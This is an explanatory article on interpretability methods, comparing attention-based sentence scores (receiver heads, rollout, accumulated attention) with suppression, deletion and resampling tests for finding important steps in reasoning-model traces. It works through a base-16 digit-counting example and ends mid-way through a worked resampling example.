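# Do attention scores and causal tests pick out the same important steps in a model's reasoning?

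## Background: attention, interventions and the meaning of importance

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. For example, suppose DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. It then proposes converting the number to decimal as a check, does the arithmetic, and gets 19. It goes back and forth over the conflict until it works out that the leading 6 is 0110 in four bits and the zero in front does not count.

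Some of those sentences mattered more than others, and people who read traces to debug a model or check it for bad behaviour would like to know which. They can look at the model's attention, the mechanism by which each new piece of text draws on earlier pieces, to see which sentences the later text draws on most. They can also intervene by hiding or replacing a sentence and seeing what changes. Looking at attention takes far less computation than intervening. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the two methods find the same sentences in reasoning traces.

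Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as one step in the reasoning. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the traces in the study averaged 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences. The researchers argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to lump separate steps together. In a shorter account of the work, Bogdan and Macar add that a sentence often expresses a single proposition, and call the sentence a reasonable starting point. The unit is still rough, since "Hmm, let's see." counts as a step in the base-16 trace, and so does the decision to convert to decimal.

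### Attention heads and their weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design from which current language models descend. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. Part of each layer processes each token separately. Another part, attention, moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel.

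At each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of the reading token, $k_j$ is the key of the token it reads from, and $d_k$ is the dimension of those vectors. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

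The sum stops at *i* because the model must not attend to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of those tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. In attention suppression, researchers do the same to an earlier sentence.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 attention heads, so a single trace comes with 1,920 tables of weights. Each weight measures the share of a head's attention that went to a token in that run, not how the output would change if the head had attended to something else. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's weighted sum. A large contribution can also be redundant because another head supplies the same information. After the first layer, the vector at a token already contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to sentence 40 may be picking up information that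 sentence 12 introduced.

### Interventions, direct effects and total effects

An intervention sets some part of a system to a chosen value from outside and compares the result with the undisturbed run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, note that "causal method" in interpretability research generally means a method of this kind. They write the effect as a difference in some output measure *m*, for an input *x* and a component *z* inside the model:

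$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

The first term is the normal run, where *z* takes its natural value. In the second, the experimenter sets *z* to another value. The same subtraction can measure the effect of a sentence in a trace. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 runs that contain the sentence, and in 50 of 100 runs where another sentence replaces it, the sentence's effect on accuracy is 30 percentage points.

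That figure is a total effect, because it includes everything the sentence caused, directly or indirectly. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes it from the direct effect, which is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes but everything in between stays fixed. Pearl cites the classic example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. With invented numbers, if the pill caused three cases per 10,000 women through its chemistry and prevented two by preventing pregnancies, its direct effect would be +3 and its total effect +1.

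In a trace, a sentence can affect the answer directly or through the sentences in between. Suppose that replacing the proposal to convert to decimal lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%, because the model never does the conversion, but that hiding the proposal while leaving the finished conversion in the text lowers accuracy only to 79%. The total effect is 40 points and the direct effect is 1 point. Both numbers are correct, but a researcher who had only one of them would judge the proposal's importance very differently depending on which one it was.

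The direct effect also depends on the level at which the intermediate steps are held fixed. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it has one if aspirin is held at a full dose. An experiment that hides one sentence and keeps the rest of the trace as written holds the intermediate text at what the original run produced, including any later sentence that repeats the hidden sentence's content.

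Accuracy is a crude outcome, since a replaced sentence can also shift the model from one wrong answer to another. Researchers therefore often compare whole probability distributions, over final answers or over the next token, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If *P* gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and *Q* gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping *P* and *Q* gives 0.22 nats, so the order matters. The divergence does not show whether the change helped or hurt the model.

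### Comparing two rankings

Attention weights and KL divergences are on different scales, so the usual comparison is between the orders in which they put the sentences. Here are two rankings of five sentences:

| Sentence | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by attention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by intervention | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A rank correlation summarizes this as a number between -1 (opposite orders) and 1 (the same order), with 0 for no relation. Spearman's rho is based on the gap *d* between each sentence's two ranks. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$ for *n* sentences, which is 0.8 here. Kendall's tau is the share of sentence pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here eight of the ten pairs agree and two do not, so tau is 0.6. Because the two measures can give different values for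 the same rankings, a rho from one study should not be compared directly with a tau from another.

Top-k overlap is the number of items that two top-k lists share, divided by *k*, so it ignores everything below the cut-off. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a comparison of explanation methods for text summarisation, calls it feature agreement. The choice of *k* matters a great deal. In the table, the overlap is 0 for *k* = 1, 1 for *k* = 2 and 0.75 for *k* = 4. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the overlap is 1 by definition once *k* covers the full set. By contrast, two random top-ten lists from a trace of 144 sentences would share about 7% of their entries on average.

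Rank correlation and overlap between the top-ranked sentences can give different results. In a long trace, most sentences may hardly matter, but their order still affects the rank correlation. Overlap is more useful for someone who only wants to find the ten sentences worth reading closely.

Attention scores would be a very good substitute for causal tests if they picked out the same sentences, because they take almost no extra computation. The model already computes its attention weights during a run. Suppressing attention takes another pass over the text for each sentence tested, and resampling takes much more computation. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each sentence position, or about 14,400 for an average trace. If a typical continuation is half a trace long, that is around 30 million tokens to analyse a text of 4,208 tokens.

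### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued over a version of this question before large language models existed. They mostly studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state as they go. A single attention layer then computed a weighted sum of the resulting word or sentence vectors, and a final layer used that sum to choose the label. Papers commonly printed heatmaps of the attention weights to explain the model's decisions.

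Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with other measures of word importance on sentiment and topic classification, diagnosis from hospital discharge summaries, question answering and textual inference. They deleted each word in turn, measured how much the output changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention ranking. For film reviews, the average Kendall's tau was about 0.3, meaning that the two rankings ordered roughly 65% of word pairs the same way. Across all the datasets, the average ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Scores based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in a word) had similarly modest correlations with attention. The deletion and gradient scores generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

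Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and these often changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was the same. They concluded that attention heatmaps do not explain predictions.

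In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the attention layer alone, whereas the previous study mostly tested the input words. They used models that classified reviews, or questions by topic. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed. Removing the highest-weighted item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in their main recurrent models, neither removal changed the label for 84% to 90% of test texts. They also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. Ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. This difference mostly disappeared in models without an encoder, the component that mixes information between neighbouring words before the attention layer. Similarly, Jain and Wallace had found that attention matched gradient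 scores much better in a simple model that processed each word separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, rerunning the binary classification tasks. They first replaced the learned weights with uniform ones and found that performance barely fell on some tasks. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960. Such tasks can't test whether attention explains a model's predictions, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed substitute weights separately for each text, without a model that would produce them. So they trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's substitutes had.

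Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested the weights by using them to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and 0.700 with the substitute weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. In their view, attention may offer an explanation, though not the only one, and whether it does depends largely on whether the reader wants a plausible story or a faithful account of what drove the output.

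Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply left only the correlation experiments from the original case unchallenged, and they found those convincing. These experiments are the part closest to the question about reasoning traces, but it was still unclear what the correlations meant. Jain and Wallace admitted that no one had established how strong a correlation should be, that unimportant words might be adding noise to tau, and that attention and the other scores might still agree on the top few words. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads and attention layers could behave differently, and that a flipped label would be too coarse a signal for a model that writes text, because almost any change alters its output.

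Researchers have since moved towards interventions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the dispute as the start of that move, but still treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that interventions must then test. *Thought Anchors* applies this approach to reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues took 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten competition-style mathematics problems, and scored the sentences by attention, suppression and resampling. For the attention score they used only receiver heads, the minority that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. This score correlated positively but weakly with the other two.

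## How attention is turned into a score for each sentence

Ranking sentences requires one number per sentence, but a transformer produces an attention weight for every pair of tokens in every head. An average trace in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has about 17 billion of these weights. Researchers reduce them to one score per sentence by choosing which heads to use and which tokens' attention to count, and these choices can change the ranking.

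### The receiver-head score

Bogdan and colleagues suspect that later text keeps attending to important sentences through a few specialised attention heads, called receiver heads. Their procedure finds these heads, then uses them to score the sentences. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) wrote the procedure out as formulas in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They use the scores to decide which sentences to delete from a trace before releasing it, so that other developers can't use the trace to train good copies of the model.

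For each head *h*, the procedure averages the token-to-token weights into a table with one row and one column per sentence:

$$\bar{A}^{h}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|s_i||s_j|} \sum_{p \in s_i} \sum_{q \in s_j} a^{h}_{pq}$$

Here $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in the later sentence *i*, and $a^h_{pq}$ is the attention weight from token *p* in that sentence to token *q* in the earlier sentence *j*. If sentence *i* has two tokens and sentence *j* has three, there are six weights between them. If one of those weights is 0.18 and the rest are zero, the entry is 0.18/6 = 0.03.

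Column *j* now shows how strongly each later sentence attends to sentence *j*. Its average is the sentence's score for that head:

$$v^{h}_{j} = \frac{1}{|D_j|} \sum_{i \in D_j} \bar{A}^{h}_{ij}, \qquad D_j = \{i : i > j + 4\}$$

The set $D_j$ leaves out nearby sentences because text tends to attend to what came just before it. Hartman and colleagues' formula requires a distance of at least five sentences. Bogdan and colleagues state a minimum of four in their main text, but in an appendix they drop the four entries below the diagonal, which makes the minimum five.

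To find the receiver heads, the procedure measures how peaked each head's scores are, using their kurtosis:

$$\kappa^{h} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v^h_j - \bar{v}^h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v^h_j - \bar{v}^h)^2\right)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of sentences with a score and $\bar{v}^h$ is their mean score. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to outliers, so kurtosis is high when a few sentences get far more attention than the rest. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which some researchers subtract to report "excess" kurtosis. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over all the traces and keep the *K* heads with the highest averages. A sentence's receiver-head score is the mean of $v^h_j$ over those heads.

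### A worked example

The table below shows one head's weights for a trace of seven sentences. For simplicity, each sentence is a single token, and the minimum distance is two sentences instead of five.

| Attention from | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 | to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1.0 | | | | | | |
| Sentence 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | | | | |
| Sentence 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | | | | |
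| Sentence 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | | | |
| Sentence 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | | |
| Sentence 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Sentence 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sentences 4 to 7 are far enough from sentence 2 to count towards its score, which is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4)/4 = 0.5. Sentences 1, 3, 4 and 5 each score 0.1, and sentences 6 and 7 have no score because no later sentence is far enough away. The mean of the five scores is 0.18, the average squared deviation is 0.0256 and the average fourth-power deviation is 0.00213. The kurtosis is therefore 0.00213/0.0256² = 3.25.

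Suppose the model has two other heads, B and C:

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |

With *K* = 2, A and B are the receiver heads. Sentence 2 gets a final score of 0.375, sentence 5 gets 0.125, and the others get 0.075. Head C, which attends most to sentence 3, does not affect these scores.

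Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their kurtosis unchanged. If head A's attention to all five sentences were a tenth as large, its kurtosis would still be 3.25, so a head that attends almost entirely to nearby text can qualify as a receiver head. Kurtosis also depends on the number of sentences. When one sentence gets all the attention and the other *n* − 1 get none, the kurtosis is *n* − 2 + 1/(*n* − 1), which is 8.1 for ten sentences and 98 for a hundred. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a blog post that repeats the head search on two smaller models, cautions that trace length and how the text is split into sentences could explain some of the differences it found.

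Hartman and colleagues change one step by subtracting the average scores of all heads in a trace from each head's scores before computing its kurtosis. A head then gets a high kurtosis only if it singles out sentences that heads in general do not. The final sentence scores still use the unadjusted attention.

In the base-16 trace, the high-scoring sentences tend to start a new part of the work or state a key conclusion. One of them, "Let me compute each term", comes before the arithmetic for the decimal conversion. Across the 20 traces, sentences that make plans, express doubt or check earlier work scored highest, and sentences that do calculations scored low.

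### How stable the score is

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether the same heads are receiver heads on different problems. They computed each head's kurtosis on half of the problems and again on the other half, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. Receiver heads are therefore fairly consistent across problems, though which heads have the highest kurtosis varies somewhat from trace to trace.

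The researchers also checked whether the 16 most peaked heads attend to the same sentences. Within a trace, the sentence scores of pairs of these heads had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads. Much of the agreement is therefore not specific to receiver heads, and some of it may reflect where sentences are in the trace.

Averaging over 16 heads removes most of the remaining noise. If single heads correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two separate groups of *K* heads will correlate at *Kr*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). For *K* = 16 and *r* = 0.60, the predicted correlation is 0.96. Disagreement among the receiver heads is therefore unlikely to explain why their score correlates only weakly with suppression and resampling.

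A different model can produce a similar ranking. Hartman and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, read the same 128 traces written by the Qwen model. Each model scored the sentences with its own receiver heads. On mathematics problems, the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 before the Llama model had any training on such traces and 0.78 afterward. This suggests that much of the ranking comes from the text and not from how the model that wrote it works.

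The agreement was weaker at the top of the lists. Hartman and colleagues measured it with Jaccard similarity, the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was 0.33 before the training, so the two models shared about half of their top five sentences. On a test of general knowledge it was 0.23, or about two shared sentences out of five.

Nobody has settled how many heads to keep. Bogdan and colleagues used 16 to compare types of sentence, 32 for the base-16 trace, and 64 to compare the scores with resampling. They also used 64 to compare sentence types in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because the differences were more pronounced with that number. The same types scored highest, but choosing a number because it gives a clearer result makes the result look stronger than it is. Hartman and colleagues used between 24 and 32 heads for their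 Qwen model. The median head in that model had an excess kurtosis of 7.5, and the top 5% were above 23.2, so even a typical head is quite peaked, and receiver heads are the extreme end of a range.

The blog post counted the top 1% of heads in each model as receiver heads, which gave 12 of 1,152 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 3 of 272 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model without special training in reasoning. Because the cut-off is a percentile, we can't tell from these counts whether reasoning models have more receiver heads. The heads were mostly in late layers in Qwen and early layers in Gemma. Bogdan and colleagues also found them mostly in late layers in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but saw no such trend in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

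### Other ways to combine the weights

The same weights can produce quite different scores. Suppose that sentence 7 in head A's table is the answer. Four rules give these scores to the sentences before it:

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention from distant later sentences | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |
| Attention from the answer only | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
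| Sum of all attention received | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three hops back from the answer | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Whichever rule they use, researchers also have to combine the heads. The simplest way is to average all of them, which measures how much attention a sentence gets overall. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models accumulate evidence from strings of letters, avoids averaging because it would mix attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions. It selects heads by how much attention they pay to the letters in a separate set of trials. This works when researchers know in advance what the heads should attend to, but for a reasoning trace they don't, and kurtosis has the advantage of not requiring that knowledge.

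*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) selects the heads that attend furthest back on average, for example the top 30%. A head that spreads its attention evenly over distant text would pass this test but fail the kurtosis test. The paper then scores each token by the average attention it gets from later tokens within a set window. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses every head. For each one, it sums the attention a step gets from steps at least four further on, then takes the highest sum from any head. A step can therefore score highly because of one head, even if it scores low in all the others. Summing also favours early steps, which have more text after them. In head A, for example, sentences 1 and 5 have the same average, but their sums are 0.5 and 0.1.

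#### Attention from the answer

Some researchers count only the attention from the answer, to find the steps the model uses directly when it writes its conclusion. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), a method for detecting false answers, adds up the attention from the answer's last token to each step. Irrelevant steps tend to score low, and so do steps that the model later repeats, because the attention goes mainly to the later copy. In the base-16 trace, the model computes 419,430 in sentence 32 and restates it in sentence 60 after checking, so this score would tend to be higher for sentence 60 than for sentence 32.

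The score also depends on which token's attention is measured. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found that in correct solutions, the focus of attention moves forward through the trace as the model writes its answer. Scores taken from the answer's last token may therefore favour late steps. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) measures attention before the model answers. It inserts a short request for a summary into the trace, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning, and averages that marker's attention over all heads and layers.

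In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) score each step by the attention it receives from every token of the final written solution, divided by the step's length. They tested each head separately on 300 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model usually got right. Three other language models labelled the steps as essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only the unanimous labels. They then measured how often a head gave an essential step a higher score than a redundant one.

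The best head did this for 95% of pairs, and in a 7-billion-parameter model the best reached 96%. Most heads did no better than chance, and some did worse. Combining a few good heads helped slightly, but adding more soon made no difference or worsened the results. This is good evidence against averaging all heads, at least for attention from the answer. It is weaker evidence that the best heads pick out the causally important steps, because the labels were other models' judgements and Nie and colleagues chose the best heads using the same questions.

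#### Accumulated attention

Researchers had already used summed attention to save memory. As a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. *H2O* (2023) limits the size of the cache by adding up the attention each token has received so far and discarding tokens with low totals:

$$S_j = \sum_{i} a_{ij}$$

The aim is to predict which tokens the model will no longer need, so a token that was vital only early on can have a misleadingly high attention total. *AhaKV* (2025) points out that later tokens have had less time to receive attention, and counts only attention from the most recent tokens. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) instead divides the total by the time a token has spent in the cache.

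*Learning how to Forget* also reports that H2O works well but that few people use it, mostly because current implementations are slow. Fast attention code never stores the full table of weights, so reading the weights to compute attention scores requires running slower code.

#### Attention over several hops

In the base-16 trace, the answer may attend only weakly to the proposal to convert to decimal, even though it relies on the conversion that followed. A multi-hop score includes such indirect links by multiplying the attention weights along each path. If the answer attends to the conversion with a weight of 0.5, and the conversion attends to the proposal with a weight of 0.6, that path contributes 0.3 to the score.

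*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced a method of this kind called attention rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies it to image classifiers, writes each layer's contribution as:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention in layer $\ell$ averaged over its heads. The identity matrix *I* represents the part of each token's vector that the layer passes on unchanged. Rollout multiplies these matrices through all the layers to estimate how much each input contributed to a chosen output position. The estimate doesn't depend on which output the model favours, so it can't show whether an input supported the final choice or counted against it.

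The 2020 paper also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow between two tokens. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so it is impractical for traces of thousands of tokens.

Victor Godet's online tool, *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors*, applies the multi-hop idea to reasoning traces and displays the result beside resampling scores. It averages the attention over all layers and heads into one matrix *A*, and scores the tokens by:

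$$s = (A^{D})^{\top} T$$

*T* marks the answer tokens and *D* is the number of hops. Tracing back from the answer requires a transpose, which the tool's printed formula omits. The choice of *D* can change which sentence scores higher. In head A, sentence 2 leads sentence 1 by 0.40 to 0.10 after one hop and by 0.50 to 0.31 after two, but sentence 1 leads by 0.53 to 0.41 after three. With more hops, nearly all the score moves to the first token, because that token can attend only to itself. The identity matrix in rollout slows this shift but doesn't stop it.

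*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) avoids the problem by tracing flow from the question to the answer. Its method, FlowTracer, keeps only paths that reach the answer and rescales the weights so that no flow is lost. A token's score is the amount of flow that passes through it. The score measures how strongly a token connects the question to the answer, so a fact the model recalls from memory could score low even if the answer depends on it.

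## How suppression, deletion and resampling score a sentence

These attention scores all describe an undisturbed run of the model. An intervention changes the run, and the sentence's score is the size of the resulting change. Bogdan and colleagues either suppress a sentence, hiding it from the later text, or resample it, having the model write something else in its place. Deletion, a variant of their suppression method, removes the sentence from the text.

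### Attention suppression

To suppress a sentence, the experimenter stops every later token from attending to it, in all heads and all layers. Each head's weights must still sum to 1, so the softmax spreads the sentence's share over the remaining tokens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide each remaining weight by the share that is left:

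$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in s} a_{ik}}$$

Here *s* is the suppressed sentence and *j* is any token outside it. If a head attends to three sentences with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppressing the first changes the other two weights to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

This formula is exact only in the first layer. From the second layer on, later tokens have different vectors, and therefore different queries, keys and values, because the model has updated them without the suppressed sentence. Full suppression recomputes everything, but Wei and colleagues save compute with an approximation that changes a single layer and ignores these differences.

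Recomputing the vectors with sentence 12 suppressed in every layer blocks some of its indirect effects. The vectors of sentence 30 no longer take in information from sentence 12, so they can't pass it on to sentence 40. Sentence 12 can still affect sentence 40 through the wording of sentence 30, including anything repeated from sentence 12.

To measure the effect, the experimenter runs the model over the original trace with the sentence suppressed. The model writes nothing new. At each position it produces a probability distribution for the next token, and the experimenter uses the KL divergence to compare this with the distribution from the ordinary run. Bogdan and colleagues take the logarithm of each divergence and average the logs over the tokens of a later sentence. The effect of sentence *i* on sentence *j* is then:

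$$E_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{|s_j|} \sum_{t \in s_j} \ln D_{KL}(P_t^{-i} \parallel P_t)$$

$P_t$ is the ordinary distribution for token *t*, $P_t^{-i}$ is the distribution with sentence *i* suppressed, and $|s_j|$ is the number of tokens in sentence *j*.

Taking logs can change which sentence looks most affected. Suppose suppression produces divergences of 1 and 0.01 at the two tokens of sentence X, and 0.2 at both tokens of sentence Y. The plain averages are 0.505 for X and 0.2 for Y, so X looks more affected. With logs, Y looks more affected, because the averages are -2.3 for X and -1.6 for Y. Cases like X are probably common, since the direction of a trace often depends on one word. The model might write "Wait" or carry on, but once the fixed text contains "Wait, but earlier I thought", much of what follows is easy to predict with or without the suppressed sentence.

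Anyone comparing published suppression scores therefore has to know whether they use logs. Wei and colleagues point out that the *Thought Anchors* paper describes the log step but that its code omits it.

Each pass measures how suppressing one sentence affects every later sentence. Repeating this for all 144 sentences of an average trace fills a triangular table with 10,296 pairs. In the table for the base-16 trace, Bogdan and colleagues found peaks that match a sensible reading of the argument. In sentence 12, the model decides to check its first answer of 20 bits. Suppressing that sentence markedly affects sentence 43, which states the conflicting answer of 19, and sentence 66, which attributes the conflict to leading zeros. Suppressing sentence 32, where the model finishes computing 419,430, markedly affects sentence 46, which starts a check of the calculations, and sentence 59, which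 accepts the result.

The researchers give each sentence a single score by averaging its effects on sentences at least five positions later, the same distance rule they use for the receiver-head score.

Suppression keeps the trace's words and token positions fixed, so only the model's internal vectors and predictions can vary. The method therefore estimates a direct effect. Bogdan and colleagues hoped it would map the logical links between sentences more precisely than resampling could. They acknowledge assuming that next-token probabilities capture what a sentence means and that the model still behaves normally with part of its text hidden.

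### Deletion

Deletion makes the same comparison after removing the sentence from the text. In a transformer, tokens can influence one another only through attention, so a sentence that no later token can attend to has no effect on later tokens. Suppression in all layers and deletion would therefore give identical results if token positions made no difference.

Deleting a sentence moves all the later text earlier by about 29 tokens, the average sentence length in these traces, whereas suppressing it leaves the later text in its original position. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the attention score between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them, so deleting sentence 12 can change how strongly sentence 13 attends to sentence 11, even though the wording of both is unchanged.

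The shift also makes the comparison harder to carry out. To compute a KL divergence, the experimenter has to match each token in the shortened text to the same token in the original. The original *Thought Anchors* code searches for a run of identical tokens just after the cut. Wei and colleagues report that this search often failed, because the text near a cut can split into tokens differently. For example, a newline that was a separate token might merge with the characters beside it. They instead find the later sentence in both versions, then step through the two copies together to align their tokens.

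Deletion has the practical advantage of not requiring access to the model's attention. An experimenter only needs to submit a text and get back the model's next-token probabilities, whereas suppression requires changing the computation inside the model.

Scores also differ in which probabilities they compare. The KL divergence covers the whole distribution, while Wei and colleagues use only the probability of the words the model actually wrote. Suppose the model wrote "decimal", and deleting an earlier sentence leaves its probability at 0.6 but changes the probabilities of two other words from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats, but the score based on "decimal" is zero. The KL score is suited to testing whether the sentence affected what the model might have written next, though the narrower score is arguably better for explaining the text it did write.

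Like suppression, deletion keeps the wording of all the other sentences fixed and estimates a direct effect. But besides changing the model's internal vectors and predictions, deletion can also shift the positions of later tokens, so its score mixes the effect of losing the sentence with the effect of the shift.

### Resampling

In resampling, the experimenter deletes the sentence and everything after it, then lets the model continue from that point. The model can then abandon a plan, try another method or reach a different answer.

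Bogdan and colleagues first measured effects on the answer with a method that takes less computation and that earlier studies had often used. They interrupted the trace after each sentence and added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", so the model had to answer at once. They did this 100 times per sentence and compared the answers given just before and just after that sentence. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect on the answer.

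A plan can't affect a forced answer until the model has carried the plan out. When the model proposes converting 66666 to decimal, it hasn't yet done the conversion and has no new evidence against 20 bits. Forced answers therefore don't measure the proposal's contribution to the correction that follows. Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers.

#### Sampling and filtering the replacements

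Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace proposes the decimal conversion. The model writes 100 continuations from the end of sentence 13, so the proposal is always present. It writes another 100 from the end of sentence 12, where it has to produce a new sentence in place of the proposal. Each continuation, or rollout, runs to a final answer.

The rollouts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Because the model generates the replacements, they are sentences it could plausibly have written at that point, unlike sentences a researcher writes and inserts.

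Comparing the answers from the two sets gives a simple score, which the researchers call resampling importance:

$$\text{importance}_r(S_i) = D_{KL}[\,p(A'_{S_i}) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,]$$

Here $p(A_{S_i})$ is the distribution of final answers with sentence $S_i$ kept, and $p(A'_{S_i})$ is the distribution when the model writes a replacement, $T_i$.

Often, though, the replacement means the same as the original. One replacement for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which rewords the original proposal. Such a rollout gives little evidence of what would have happened without the proposal. With another replacement, the model instead began converting the first digit to binary, and that rollout ended in a wrong answer.

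The researchers filter out the repeats with a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The measure of this is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

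They discard every replacement with a similarity of 0.8 or more to the original. The answers from the remaining rollouts give the counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,]$$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences have a similarity below the threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose 80 of the 100 rollouts with the proposal end in 19 bits and 20 end in 20 bits. Of the 100 replacements, 50 repeat the proposal, and 40 of their rollouts end in 19 bits. The other 50 differ from it, and only 20 of their rollouts end in 19 bits.

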